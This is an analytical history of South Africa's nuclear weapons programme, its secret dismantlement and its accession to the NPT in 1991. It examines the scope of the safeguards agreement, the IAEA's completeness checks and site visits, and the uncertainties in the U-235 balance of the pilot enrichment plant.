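# Voluntary transparency in South Africa's verified nuclear disarmament

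## Nuclear safeguards and South Africa's weapons programme to 1989

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given all of them up. It finished six between 1979 and 1989, took them apart in secret, and joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in July 1991. Nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised under this 1968 treaty not to get any. The public learned of the bombs only in March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk described the programme to Parliament and invited international inspectors to examine its sites and records.

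The government now had to convince others that six was the true number of bombs and that no bomb material remained hidden. This was difficult because a state cannot show an inspector the absence of a bomb, and South Africa had hidden its programme for the better part of two decades. Voluntary transparency, meaning information or access that a state gives beyond what law or treaty requires, is part of what made its claims credible. How far South Africa went beyond its obligations depends on what those obligations were in 1991, and explaining them requires some physics and more law.

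### Enriched uranium and the treaty

Natural uranium is almost all U-238. About 0.7 per cent of it is U-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment means raising that share. The Koeberg power station near Cape Town needs fuel enriched to 3.25 per cent. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more is, by convention, called highly enriched uranium (HEU). The uranium in South Africa's first bomb was enriched to about 80 per cent.

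Uranium fed into an enrichment plant comes out as enriched product or as depleted uranium, called tails, apart from what sticks to the equipment or escapes. The tails still contain some U-235. A thousand kilograms of natural uranium contain about 7 kilograms of U-235, so if the tails contain 3 kilograms, roughly 4 went into the product or were lost. This calculation is called a U-235 balance. With good records, it can give an estimate of a plant's past production even long after the plant has closed.

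The NPT divides its members into two classes. According to a summary by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, the nuclear-weapon states are the five that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members join as non-nuclear-weapon states, which may not make or acquire nuclear explosives and must accept safeguards, the IAEA's accounting checks and inspections. South Africa's first bomb dates from 1979, so the country could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which meant giving up its bombs.

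South Africa already belonged to the IAEA, but membership alone did not give inspectors the right to enter. *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013) explains that safeguards depend on a state's consent, which it usually gives by signing an agreement. Before 1991 South Africa had given only narrow consent.

### From single facilities to all nuclear material

Liou's *Legally bound* describes the older agreements as item-specific, meaning that the IAEA applied safeguards only to the material, facilities and equipment they named. South Africa had signed such agreements for particular reactors. One, with the United States, covered the American-supplied research reactor SAFARI-1 from its start in 1965. Another, with France and the IAEA, covered Koeberg (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement of 5 January 1977*, 1977).

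Neither agreement covered the pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria, known as the Y Plant, which made the country's HEU. IAEA inspectors could therefore check SAFARI-1 year after year while a nearby plant produced bomb material that was not in any international account. Running the plant did not violate those agreements. It also made fuel for SAFARI-1 after the United States stopped supplying any in 1976. India, Israel and Pakistan, all outside the NPT, still have agreements of this older kind.

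A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all of a state's nuclear material in peaceful use, whoever supplied it and wherever it is. South Africa signed its agreement, INFCIRC/394, on 16 September 1991, and it took effect the same day. The French text, the IAEA's *Accord du 16 septembre 1991 entre le Gouvernement de la République sud-africaine* (1991), closely follows the standard model, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). South Africa's agreement suspended safeguards under the older agreements and replaced them with much broader duties.

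South Africa first had to submit an initial report listing all nuclear material covered by the agreement, as of the last day of the month in which the agreement took effect. The government had thirty days to send the report, and the agency received it on the last of them, 30 October 1991, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). The government also had to describe each existing nuclear facility's purpose, capacity, location and layout, how material moved through it and how the operator kept accounts. It had to keep accounting and operating records for at least five years and admit inspectors, first to check the initial report and then at regular intervals.

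These duties were limited. The IAEA undertook to ask only for the minimum information it needed, and mining and ore processing stayed outside the system. No article calls for a history of past weapons work, and the agreement required little history of any kind. Even if applied backwards from September 1991, the five-year rule would have reached only to 1986, when the pilot enrichment plant had already been in full operation for nine years.

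The model agreement defines a facility as a reactor, one of several kinds of nuclear plant, a separate store, or any location that customarily uses more than a small quantity of nuclear material. A workshop where South Africa had built bombs, but which it had emptied of uranium before the agreement took effect, is hard to fit under that definition.

Stumpf (1995), who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, concluded that South Africa had no obligation to reveal the bombs because the NPT binds a state only from the date it joins. The IAEA's members had asked the agency to verify that South Africa's list of materials and facilities was complete, but in his view that request did not cover projects that had ended before accession. Stumpf had an obvious interest in this reading, since he had helped to keep the secret. But Kelley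 (2020), an American weapons engineer who served on the IAEA's team in 1993, takes much the same view in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*. He writes that South Africa did not even have to say where its HEU had come from.

That last claim may go a little too far. The agreement requires the state to clarify any of its reports when the IAEA asks, as far as is relevant to safeguards, and an inadequate explanation is a ground for further inspection. A state with no duty to volunteer its history may therefore still have to answer questions about it. Stumpf partly conceded this. He said that where a country has run a large nuclear industry, inspectors will have to look into the past, because otherwise they cannot tell whether anything undeclared remains.

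### Correctness, completeness and special inspections

A state's declaration is correct if the material it lists is present in the stated amount, and complete if it omits nothing the state should have declared. Suppose a state declares 100 kilograms of HEU in a single vault, and inspectors weigh and sample the metal and find 100 kilograms at the stated enrichment. The declaration is correct, but it may still be incomplete. If the enrichment plant's feed and tails suggest that the plant made 120 kilograms, weighing the metal in the vault cannot show whether the other 20 are measurement error that built up over the years, uranium stuck in scrapped pipework, or metal in a building the state never mentioned.

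The inspectors also cannot freely enter the building. On routine visits, the model agreement gives them access only to the records and to "strategic points" agreed beforehand with the state. When they check the initial report, they may give at least a week's notice and visit any location where the report or their own inspections indicate nuclear material, but neither has indicated any in this building.

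The remaining option is a special inspection, which the IAEA may seek if it considers the state's information, including its explanations, inadequate for the agency's task. The agency and the state must first consult, and inspectors need the state's agreement to visit additional places. If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which can call for urgent action. If the agency still cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, the board can report the case to the United Nations Security Council. Stumpf, with Iraq and North Korea in mind, warned that this procedure very easily becomes confrontational. The Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it, was still six years away in 1991.

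### Peaceful explosives, test shafts and a deterrent

South Africa has said that its work on nuclear explosives began with an interest in using them for mining. In the 1960s the United States was developing nuclear explosives for civil engineering under the name Plowshare. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Board, a forerunner of the AEC, set up a committee to study how South African mines could use such explosives. The minister of mining approved secret research on explosive devices in March 1971. Prime Minister John Vorster had already announced the country's uranium enrichment work to Parliament in July 1970, stressing its peaceful purpose and offering to accept international safeguards on certain conditions.

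South African officials never agreed on when the explosives programme became a weapons programme. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) lists the competing dates. De Klerk put the decision as early as 1974, as did the IAEA's inspectors, who reported that the prime minister had approved a limited deterrent that year. Stumpf said the 1974 approval was for a peaceful explosive and a site to test it, and that the official aim changed only in about 1977. Armscor, the state arms company that later built most of the weapons, gave the date as October 1978, a month after P. W. Botha became prime minister. An American intelligence report from 1983 put it in 1973.

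The engineering does not show when the programme became military, because peaceful and military nuclear explosives require much the same early work. The programme's secrecy does not settle the date either, since Stumpf attributed it to the sensitivity of the enrichment project and the hostile reaction to India's "peaceful" nuclear test of 1974. Kelley thinks senior officials at the Atomic Energy Board probably had military ambitions by then. The earlier date is better supported, because the IAEA team drew on official documents and programme records as well as interviews, while a later date gives Stumpf's own organisation a longer civilian past. But the government had most of the classified papers destroyed before it disclosed anything, so the question will probably remain open. The date hardly matters for the uranium accounts, because the pilot enrichment plant produced its first small quantity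 of HEU in January 1978, after all but the latest of the proposed dates.

South Africa's weapons programme lost much of its secrecy before the country had any bomb material. Work on two test shafts began in 1975 at Vastrap, in the Kalahari desert, and the second was ready in 1977. The Atomic Energy Board had also built a full-scale device, which it planned to try out there that August with depleted uranium in place of HEU. On 30 July a Soviet satellite spotted the site. The Soviet Union told the United States, both put pressure on South Africa, and the government abandoned the shafts. Pabian (1995), in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*, judges that the episode removed most of the remaining doubt about South Africa's intentions and capabilities.

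In April 1978 the government adopted a three-phase deterrence strategy that did not call for using the bombs in war. In the first phase it would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. If South African territory came under threat, for instance from the Cuban forces in Angola, it would move to the second phase and consider privately telling the United States or other powers about the weapons. If that brought no outside help, it would consider a public announcement or an underground test in the third phase. Stumpf said that the strategy never went beyond the first phase.

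The weapons' value thus lay entirely in uncertainty, which inspections would have removed. The South African foreign ministry came close to admitting this in a secret memorandum to the American government in May 1981, which Pabian quotes from a leaked copy. It argued that joining the NPT would "set the minds of its would-be attackers at rest". Stumpf gave a different but compatible reason for staying out. The United States had cut off reactor fuel, the IAEA's board had given South Africa's seat to Egypt in 1977, and the government concluded that membership would bring it nothing while apartheid lasted. The memorandum also described South Africa's nuclear programmes as peaceful, eighteen months after the country had completed its first nuclear device. That assurance gave people a reason to doubt South African declarations in the 1990s.

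### Six devices and part of a seventh

The first device with an HEU core dates from November 1979. It was fit only for an underground demonstration and remained so. Two months earlier, on 22 September, an American satellite had recorded a double flash near the southern tip of Africa that looked like a small nuclear explosion, and South Africa became the prime suspect. A panel of scientists appointed by President Jimmy Carter thought a nuclear explosion unlikely, but several American agencies and laboratories disagreed. Stumpf's main defence was that South Africa had no complete device until November. He added that no South African station had measured any fallout. The argument from dates is reasonable, but it depends on South Africa's own production history and therefore on the accuracy of the underlying records.

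Also in 1979, the government gave Armscor the job of building weapons and left the AEC's predecessors to supply the HEU. Armscor's new plant, the Circle, opened in May 1981 about 15 kilometres from the nuclear research centre at Pelindaba. Stumpf and the IAEA date the first deliverable prototype to December 1982, while Barletta and Ellington list Armscor's first device under April of that year. In September 1985 the government capped the programme at seven devices and stopped all work towards plutonium weapons, but allowed research on more advanced designs to continue.

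Accounts differ on how smoothly production went. Stumpf described an orderly pace of less than one device a year. The IAEA reported that the first fully qualified model was not ready until August 1987, and attributed the delay to strict safety and security testing. According to Kelley, a trial in about 1982 exposed a serious safety defect in the mechanical design, and South Africa produced no complete device until 1988. He takes the long wait as a sign that the weapons were never vital to the war in Angola, which was going badly for South Africa in those years.

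The final count is not disputed. When de Klerk's government decided in November 1989 to stop production, South Africa had the demonstration device and five deliverable ones. Armscor had also made the HEU core and some other parts for a seventh.

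## Secret dismantlement and a partial declaration, 1989 to early 1993

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon asked officials how South Africa could dismantle its weapons completely and then join the NPT. He approved their report in principle that November. The programme was still growing when he stopped it. According to Kelley, most of the usable weapons dated from 1988 and 1989. David Albright wrote in a 1994 history for the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) in Washington that Armscor was just completing a larger complex, the Advena Central Laboratories, and planned to replace all seven devices with better ones by 2000.

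### Why the government gave up the weapons

De Klerk said South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons because it no longer needed them. South Africa, Angola and Cuba reached a ceasefire in August 1988. In December they signed an agreement that sent the Cuban troops home from Angola and opened the way to independence for Namibia, which South Africa had ruled. The Berlin Wall fell a year later. Pabian quotes de Klerk as saying that a nuclear deterrent had become "not only superfluous, but in fact an obstacle" to the country's foreign relations.

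The timing supports him, though not perfectly, because the previous government did not treat the ceasefire as a reason to stop. In September and October 1988, with Cuban troops still in Angola, Armscor built an iron shed over one of the two old test shafts at Vastrap, pumped out the water and checked that the shaft was still usable. Pabian got this date from people involved. Armscor had first given the year as 1987, and Renfrew Christie, a South African academic, had concluded that the threat of a test helped to get the Cubans out of Angola. If Pabian's date is right, the work was done too late to have had that effect and was a precaution in case the peace failed.

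The end of the war removed the official reason for the weapons, but nobody acted until the peace had held for a year and a new president had taken over. Stumpf concluded that giving up nuclear weapons takes a political decision by a country's leader, and that technical or military decisions will probably not achieve it. The armed forces may have made de Klerk's decision easier. Kelley found few military requirements in the programme's papers and thinks the defence force never really embraced the weapons, which were of little use in the war it was fighting.

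Money is a weaker explanation for the reversal. One official told ISIS that P. W. Botha capped the programme in 1985 because he saw that its costs could escalate, and Stumpf thinks the cap was possibly the first sign of the later reversal. But the whole programme cost less than 680 million rand, about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate, and the government later paid for Advena.

Sanctions and the wish for acceptance abroad may explain more. From January 1987, the American Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act banned nuclear cooperation with South Africa until it joined the NPT. It also banned imports of South African uranium oxide. The IAEA's members kept debating whether to expel South Africa, and Pabian notes that South African offers to discuss the treaty usually came just before those meetings. The government evidently knew it could use its signature to bargain. But sanctions had been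 tightening since the mid-1970s, and Pabian thinks that, if anything, they had made South Africa more determined to have the bomb. Stumpf thought the American decision to cut off reactor fuel had the same effect and lost the United States what little influence it had.

According to Stumpf, joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty became more valuable as foreign governments came to understand South Africa's political reforms, with membership offering distinct advantages, especially in Africa. Stumpf was defending a policy he had helped to carry out, but the government's conduct supports his account, since it tied dismantling to the treaty from de Klerk's first instruction. If only the fading threat had mattered, the government could have stored the weapons, or scrapped them and stayed outside the treaty, and avoided the inspections.

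Many outsiders suspected that the white government had a different motive, to keep the bomb from its successor. Pabian calls this the risk of "nuclear inheritance" and thinks de Klerk's government must have worried about it, although he concedes that the government never officially said so. The evidence is thin. One unnamed South African official said that the government had joined the treaty out of "concern" for the future. There were also press reports that a government led by the African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement that won the 1994 election, might pass weapon-grade uranium to Libya, Cuba, Iran or the Palestine Liberation Organization. Those reports date from late 1992, three years after the decision. The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* acknowledges that de Klerk denied this motive but doubts that his security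 services thought as he did.

The government's conduct is ambiguous. It destroyed the weapons and most of the papers before the ANC could take office, but it kept the HEU at Pelindaba, where the next government would inherit it. That government would also be subject to inspections, so the outgoing one may have joined the treaty to constrain its successor as well as to please foreigners.

The motive somewhat affects how far to trust what South Africa later declared. The government had little reason to hold back uranium if it simply had no further use for nuclear weapons, but if it chiefly feared its successor, it might have wanted to keep a reserve out of the successor's reach. In late 1992 the ANC charged that some weapon-grade material might be hidden. The reduced threat and the wish for acceptance are much better supported as motives than fear of a successor, and they are enough to explain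 the decision, though they do not rule out that fear.

### Taking the weapons apart

De Klerk gave the work to a steering committee of senior officials from the AEC, Armscor and the defence force, chaired by Stumpf. The AEC made its last HEU in November 1989 and shut the pilot enrichment plant on 1 February 1990. De Klerk issued a written order on 26 February, which Stumpf treats as the official end of the weapons programme. According to ISIS's summary, the order was to end the programme, dismantle every existing weapon, melt down the nuclear material and return it to the AEC in preparation for joining the NPT.

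AEC staff began at once to take apart the section of the plant that had enriched uranium to the highest level. Armscor's staff began dismantling the weapons only in July 1990, after officials had written safety and security procedures. They removed the highly enriched uranium from each device, melted it and cast it into ingots at the Circle, where they had built the weapons. They kept the ingots in a vault, on shelves designed to prevent an accidental chain reaction.

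The ingots went to the AEC at Pelindaba at night. At first Armscor had soldiers patrol the road, but nearby residents noticed them and one demanded to know what was going on. Armscor withdrew the patrols, and later shipments aroused less curiosity.

De Klerk also appointed an auditor to check the entire process. The auditor, whom Stumpf describes only as an eminent retired academic, was independent of the organisations doing the work, but he was the president's appointee. No foreign observer saw any of the process, so inspectors who later wanted to trace the uranium from the weapons to the store would have to rely on South African records.

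Melting the HEU destroyed evidence that would have helped verification. An inspector can weigh an ingot and measure its enrichment, but can no longer tell from its shape that it was once part of a weapon, or which one. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, says the first lesson for future cases is that nobody should destroy evidence before a thorough analysis is possible.

Once the last HEU had gone, Armscor cleaned the Circle far more thoroughly than a change of use required. Workers took out walls, broke up the concrete floor of the main uranium workshop and brought radioactivity down to natural background levels. An Armscor official told ISIS they wanted the room clean enough for the government to plausibly deny that the programme had ever existed. Several officials did not believe anyone would ever reveal it.

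### The last uranium and the date of accession

In March 1993 de Klerk told Parliament that South Africa had fully dismantled its deterrent before it joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. Stumpf repeated this in a 1995 speech, but he also said that dismantling was "essentially complete" towards the end of June 1991 and that the last HEU returned to the AEC during the night of 5 to 6 September. ISIS likewise found that some of the HEU had not yet reached the AEC when South Africa joined. South Africa therefore still had weapons HEU at its bomb factory for eight weeks after joining the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

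This does not necessarily mean that it still had a bomb. The remaining HEU was most likely already out of the weapons and waiting to be recast or transported. But neither account gives the date when Armscor opened the last device or melted the last core, so the evidence supports nothing stronger than "essentially complete".

Armscor also kept the weapons' main non-nuclear parts, detailed design drawings, and photographs of components. It began to destroy many of these only in 1992 and was still destroying less important parts in 1994. De Klerk's statement is probably true in the sense that no usable weapon existed on 10 July 1991, but not if "fully dismantled" means that South Africa could no longer easily rebuild one.

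The delay does not seem to have broken the treaty, which lets a non-nuclear-weapon state own HEU under safeguards. The more important deadline was 16 September, when the safeguards agreement took effect, and South Africa finished the shipments ten days before it. The initial report then listed all nuclear material as of 30 September, when the AEC held the HEU. If the shipments had finished a few weeks later, the Circle would have held far more than a small quantity of nuclear material, and South Africa could hardly have left the Circle off the list of facilities.

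The government had some control over this timetable. Stumpf took part in talks on a safeguards agreement while his committee was dismantling the weapons. In the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1991), the agency's Director General reports that he discussed the agreement with Stumpf and a senior South African diplomat on 25 February 1991 and continued the talks in South Africa in March. South Africa joined the treaty when the dismantlement was nearly finished and signed the safeguards agreement almost ten weeks later (seven, according to Stumpf's speech).

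### Reasons for silence in 1991

Stumpf said the government considered very carefully whether to announce the former programme when it joined the treaty, and decided against it. According to ISIS, he explained that the government feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq, and that political strife at home made it difficult to acknowledge the weapons.

The fear of inspections was understandable in mid-1991, because inspectors had gone into Iraq that year under a Security Council resolution that let them enter any facility and question anyone they chose. But Iraq had lost a war and seriously violated its safeguards agreement, while South Africa had built its weapons outside the treaty and had already dismantled them. An early announcement might have made a confrontation less likely. Stumpf came close to this view when he said that openness by the joining state serves the treaty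 far better than special inspections do.

The example of Iraq also cannot explain the original decision to keep the programme secret until after accession. By Stumpf's own chronology, the government made that decision when it approved the dismantling, long before any inspector went to Iraq to look for weapons. He attributed it to unspecified "internal and external political factors". The government may have stayed silent after July 1991 because of the example of Iraq, but the domestic reason explains the secrecy over the whole period better, since de Klerk was negotiating the end of white rule with opponents who already distrusted him. Both reasons are hard to reconcile with the work at the Circle, where Armscor was preparing to deny the programme permanently.

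### The initial report and the request for completeness

African governments wanted South Africa's declarations independently verified. On 18 September 1991, two days after the safeguards agreement took effect, Zaire submitted a draft resolution on behalf of the African states to the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of its members. The draft, printed in a second IAEA paper, *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1991), described "full disclosure" of the country's nuclear installations and materials as essential to the region's peace and security. It called for the Director General to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete and report back, and for the subject to be on the next year's agenda. The conference asked the Director General to carry out the verification, and the United Nations General Assembly made a similar request that November.

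This went beyond the usual check that an initial report is correct. However, the wording was narrower than the African states' suspicions. It covered installations and material but did not mention weapons or past activities, an omission Stumpf later relied on.

The initial report of 30 October listed Koeberg, the SAFARI-1 reactor, plants for converting uranium and making fuel, several laboratories and waste stores, and two enrichment plants. The enrichment plants were the pilot plant, by then closed, and a larger "semi-commercial" plant that made low-enriched fuel for Koeberg. The report omitted the Circle, the test site at Vastrap, and Building 5000, an isolated building at Pelindaba that belonged to the early weapons work.

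South Africa did declare the HEU, including hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. In Kelley's account, this was the first official sign that there had been a weapons programme. The inference was easy to draw because South Africa had no obvious civilian use for so much weapon-grade uranium. Koeberg runs on low-enriched uranium, and the AEC had been making fuel for SAFARI-1 at 45 per cent enrichment.

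The first inspectors arrived in November 1991 and, according to ISIS, soon suspected that the metal had been for nuclear weapons. They did not say so publicly because the IAEA's rules forbid it to publish confidential safeguards information, and South Africa insisted on strict compliance. Information leaked nonetheless. Newspapers first reported that the stockpile existed, then estimated its size, and later described old weapons buildings at Pelindaba. The ANC learned about the programme partly from these reports.

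South Africa had therefore declared its HEU, the most incriminating thing it had, and left out places that were by then nearly empty. This makes sense if the government wanted to keep its secret without breaking its new agreement. Leaving out a gutted workshop was much easier to defend than hiding the HEU, which would have been a plain violation and disastrous if inspectors had found it.

The AEC also gave inspectors more than the agreement required. It wrote a separate report on the completeness of its inventory, with a summary of past production and transfers. When inspectors said the operating records it first offered were not enough, it handed over more, including some from the mid-1970s that were far older than any it had to keep. Those records were essential because the U-235 balances of both enrichment plants showed apparent discrepancies.

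### The site visits of 1992

A team of senior safeguards officials examined whether South Africa's declaration was complete from December 1991 to August 1992. The resulting IAEA report, *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), credits South Africa with giving the team access to every place it asked to see. South African officials called their approach a policy of transparency. Stumpf described it as a standing invitation to visit "anywhere, any time, any place – within reason", and said the government had accepted the principle even before it joined the NPT.

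The AEC was this open about some sensitive subjects. It showed the team its abandoned work on gas centrifuges, another way of enriching uranium, including rotors, test stands and the hall where it had planned to install 48 machines. The team also saw the laboratories for a new laser enrichment project. But when the inspectors visited places where South Africa had worked on weapons, their hosts' explanations did not mention the weapons.

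The team asked to visit Vastrap because of information it had received. There it found a corrugated-metal building about 20 metres square, with a large concrete ramp on the floor. Its hosts said that the air force, which used the range for target practice, kept the building as a store and workshop. Armscor had in fact put it up in 1988 to hide its work on the test shaft. ISIS reports that the military had also held target practice as cover during the earlier shaft inspection, and that Armscor had carried away water from the shaft in containers so that wet ground would not alert foreign intelligence agencies.

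The inspectors took environmental samples in and around the shed, which stood over a nuclear test shaft. Their report does not mention the shaft. They reported no evidence that anyone had used the site to test nuclear explosives, which was accurate because South Africa had never carried out a test there. The finding also shows the limits of sampling, which can detect traces of nuclear material but not an intention to use it.

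The AEC's explanation of Building 5000 was closer to the truth. It called the building a general-purpose critical facility, a place for experiments in which nuclear material just reaches a chain reaction. Officials said the AEC's Reactor Development Group had run it and had abandoned it in the early 1980s. The inspectors found the building unoccupied, with only some old equipment and a little radioactive waste inside, which fitted this account. The AEC did not mention that the critical experiment there had used the HEU for the first nuclear device, to confirm that the device would work. According to ISIS, the AEC never loaded the facility with HEU again, even for civilian experiments, so "general-purpose" overstated its use. The IAEA knew to ask about the building only because Western intelligence had told it.

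A third explanation has received less attention. The AEC told the team that it had chosen a site near Mossel Bay, on the Cape coast, for a research reactor but had dropped the project. Nothing had been built there, so the team did not visit. The location was probably Gouriqua, which Pabian identifies as a site for research on producing plutonium and tritium, both of which can be used in weapons. Stumpf said the reactor was meant to test Koeberg fuel, but that officials had also studied using it to make both materials.

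The AEC also refused to name the suppliers of uranium it had imported outside safeguards, so it withheld the shipping documents. It did tell inspectors about the imports, including a shipment of low-enriched uranium in 1981. ISIS later identified China as a source of low-enriched uranium and France as a source of small amounts of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use. The refusal damaged trust less than the stories about the buildings, because the inspectors knew what was being withheld and the IAEA could say so in its report. But it weakened the accounts, since nobody could check the AEC's import figures against the sellers' papers.

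Jodi Lieberman, who has worked on arms control in the American government, makes a harsher charge in Sokolski's *Nuclear Weapons Materials Gone Missing* (2014). She writes that the AEC told its employees to lie to inspectors about undeclared facilities, and that this continued until de Klerk's announcement. She gives no source for the instruction. The explanations in the IAEA's report do not quite prove lying, because each could be true but incomplete. The air force may have stored things in the shed, for example. But the inspectors were trying to find out what these places had been, and the answers gave them a false impression.

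The team reported finding no evidence that the list of facilities or the inventory of material was incomplete, and the IAEA added that it had no other information suggesting undeclared facilities or material. These statements are compatible with the inspectors' private suspicions, since a weapons programme that has ended need not leave an undeclared facility behind. But the only reference to nuclear weapons in the report's text is the sentence about testing at Vastrap, and a delegate who read the report would not have learned that inspectors suspected anything.

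Governments with their own intelligence were less sure about the uranium. Lieberman quotes a US State Department memorandum of 26 August 1992, written about a week before the IAEA's report. The department's analysts found some evidence that the declaration was honest and some that South Africa was cheating, and they saw no basis for concluding that cheating was more likely.

### Whether the omissions broke any rule

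Others also defend Stumpf's view that South Africa did not have to account for a programme that had already ended. Kelley maintains that the country violated no international agreement. According to ISIS, South Africa had no duty to declare Building 5000 because it had to declare only the nuclear facilities that existed when it signed.

Olli Heinonen, who later headed the IAEA's safeguards department, is more critical in his own chapter of the Sokolski volume. He writes that South Africa's declaration was meant to contain all information on all nuclear material subject to safeguards, but omitted the weapons side of the programme and the facilities where that work took place. He adds that the records South Africa supplied did not mention turning HEU into metal and then into weapon parts. He may be overstating the point about metal, because the IAEA's 1992 report mentions HEU metal and says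 that some of it became reactor fuel, though it does not mention weapon parts.

Lieberman objects mainly to the lack of candour. She asks how a government could expect inspectors to believe it after misleading them and shredding some 12,000 documents. Neither she nor Heinonen says outright that South Africa broke its safeguards agreement, so the two sides disagree less about the law than they seem to.

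The rules were strictest about nuclear material, and South Africa appears to have complied with that part, because its initial report included the HEU from the weapons. It also had a fairly good case for leaving out the Circle, since Armscor had removed all the uranium from it ten days before the agreement took effect.

Building 5000 is harder to judge. The AEC listed the closed pilot enrichment plant, so closure alone did not keep a site off the list. The difference may be that the plant still had uranium stuck in its equipment, while Building 5000 held only a little waste. That distinction is reasonable, but the AEC drew it while it had a secret to protect.

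The defence is weakest on the cover stories, because South Africa had a duty to clarify its reports when the IAEA asked. Stumpf's argument concerns what a state must volunteer about its past, and it does not excuse misleading inspectors who had asked a direct question. A South African lawyer could reply that neither Vastrap nor Building 5000 was in the initial report, and that inspectors saw them only because the government had offered access beyond what the agreement required, so a misleading answer at either site broke no article. But South Africa had promised to help the IAEA find out whether its declaration was complete, and the visits were part of that work.

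## Checking fifteen years of uranium production, 1991 to 1995

Vastrap and Building 5000 held almost no nuclear material when inspectors saw them, so the misleading answers about them did not affect the uranium accounts. The HEU was more serious because South Africa had declared hundreds of kilograms, and a few dozen more in an undeclared store would have been enough for a bomb. To find out whether any was missing, the IAEA had to work out how much HEU the pilot enrichment plant had made between 1978 and 1989 and compare the result with what the AEC now held.

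Checking the declared material was easier. Inspectors measured it, and in 1992 they took stock of all the country's nuclear facilities at almost the same time, which makes it hard for an operator to show them the same uranium in two places. By September 1993 they had made 22 trips and more than 150 inspections. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, who had all worked in the IAEA's safeguards department, wrote in *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (1995) that the initial report needed a number of corrections, which they thought unsurprising. Some fixed errors that inspectors had found, and others replaced the AEC's estimates with measurements, for example of uranium that workers recovered while cleaning old equipment.

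### The U-235 balance

A separate team, in which Demetrius Perricos was a leading figure, checked whether the declaration was complete. It began by comparing the declared stock with what the AEC said it had produced, imported and used. The AEC had blended some HEU with natural or low-enriched uranium to make Koeberg fuel and turned some into metal, part of which went into fuel for SAFARI-1. The accounts of the plants that did this work agreed with the HEU in the initial report. This showed that the AEC could account for the HEU it said it had made, but did not rule out that it had made more.

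The team therefore went back to the uranium that had entered the enrichment plant and drew up a U-235 balance for the plant's whole life:

U-235 in feed = U-235 in product + U-235 in tails + U-235 in losses

Nuclear accountants put the same idea in a standard formula for "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = beginning inventory + additions − removals − ending inventory

For the pilot enrichment plant, the beginning inventory was zero and the additions were the feed. The removals were the enriched product, the tails and any measured waste, and the ending inventory was whatever uranium remained in the equipment. A positive result means that there is less material than the records imply. (In his chapter of Sokolski's volume, Heinonen's printed formula adds the ending inventory instead of subtracting it, which must be a mistake.)

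Measurement errors also produce MUF, so a positive figure does not prove that anyone took material. The United States cannot account for almost six tonnes of the material from its own weapons programme, according to another chapter of the same volume. American officials have mostly blamed poor measurements, clerical errors, and material stuck in pipes and filters. But Sokolski also maintains that at least 100 kilograms of American weapon-grade uranium went from a contractor to Israel in the 1960s. If he is right, a gap that is mostly due to errors and trapped material can still include stolen uranium.

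In 1992 the team found apparent discrepancies at both enrichment plants, with some U-235 seeming to be missing. The AEC had calculated its own yearly MUF figures for financial audits, but the team set them aside as too uncertain. The plant had lacked instruments to measure the uranium inside its equipment, and managers had been unwilling to stop production to drain the condensers for a proper count.

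Most of the uncertainty came from the tails. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, reconstructed the pilot plant's balance from outside the IAEA. Thomas Cochran worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. He used figures the AEC had made public and one it had not, the weight of the tails, which he got from other sources. His estimates give roughly this balance:

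| Material | Uranium (kg) | U-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium fed in | 374,000 | 2,660 |
| Tails | 370,643 | 1,690 |
| HEU, expressed as 90 per cent material | 843 | 758 |
| SAFARI-1 fuel at 45 per cent | 80 | 36 |
| Koeberg fuel at 3.25 per cent | 2,482 | 81 |
| Filling the plant at its two start-ups | not estimated | 95 |

The feed total and the last line follow from Cochran's other numbers. The feed necessarily equals everything else because he calculated the HEU from the tails. The tails held more than twice as much U-235 as the HEU. The AEC had measured the HEU precisely, but it had not accurately weighed or analysed the tails, which plant managers thought nearly worthless. The U-235 content of the tails had varied between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent over the years, and operators had filled each cylinder in layers, typically five or six, so a sample from one layer might not represent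 the rest.

Even a tiny error in the figure for the tails' average U-235 content matters. The AEC put it at 0.456 per cent. If it were really 0.466 per cent, the 370,643 kilograms of tails would contain 37 kilograms more U-235. Lieberman puts the HEU in each South African weapon at 55 kilograms. At 90 per cent enrichment, that contains about 50 kilograms of U-235, so the error would equal about three-quarters of the amount in one weapon. Random errors in individual cylinders would largely cancel out, but systematic errors would add up, for instance if an instrument always read low or a clerk always entered the planned value instead of a measured one.

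The AEC's own estimate of the uncertainty was seven times larger than in this example, with one standard deviation equal to 0.071 of a percentage point, or 15.6 per cent of the measured value. The HEU figure comes from a subtraction, which makes the relative error larger still. The plant had removed only 0.255 of a percentage point of U-235 from natural uranium, and 0.071 is more than a quarter of that. Cochran concluded that the HEU should contain about 758 kilograms of U-235, give or take 526 kilograms at two standard deviations. (His abstract gives 256 kilograms, but the AEC's figures support 526.) That margin is enough for about ten weapons, so the balance alone could not show whether South Africa had hidden several bombs' worth of HEU.

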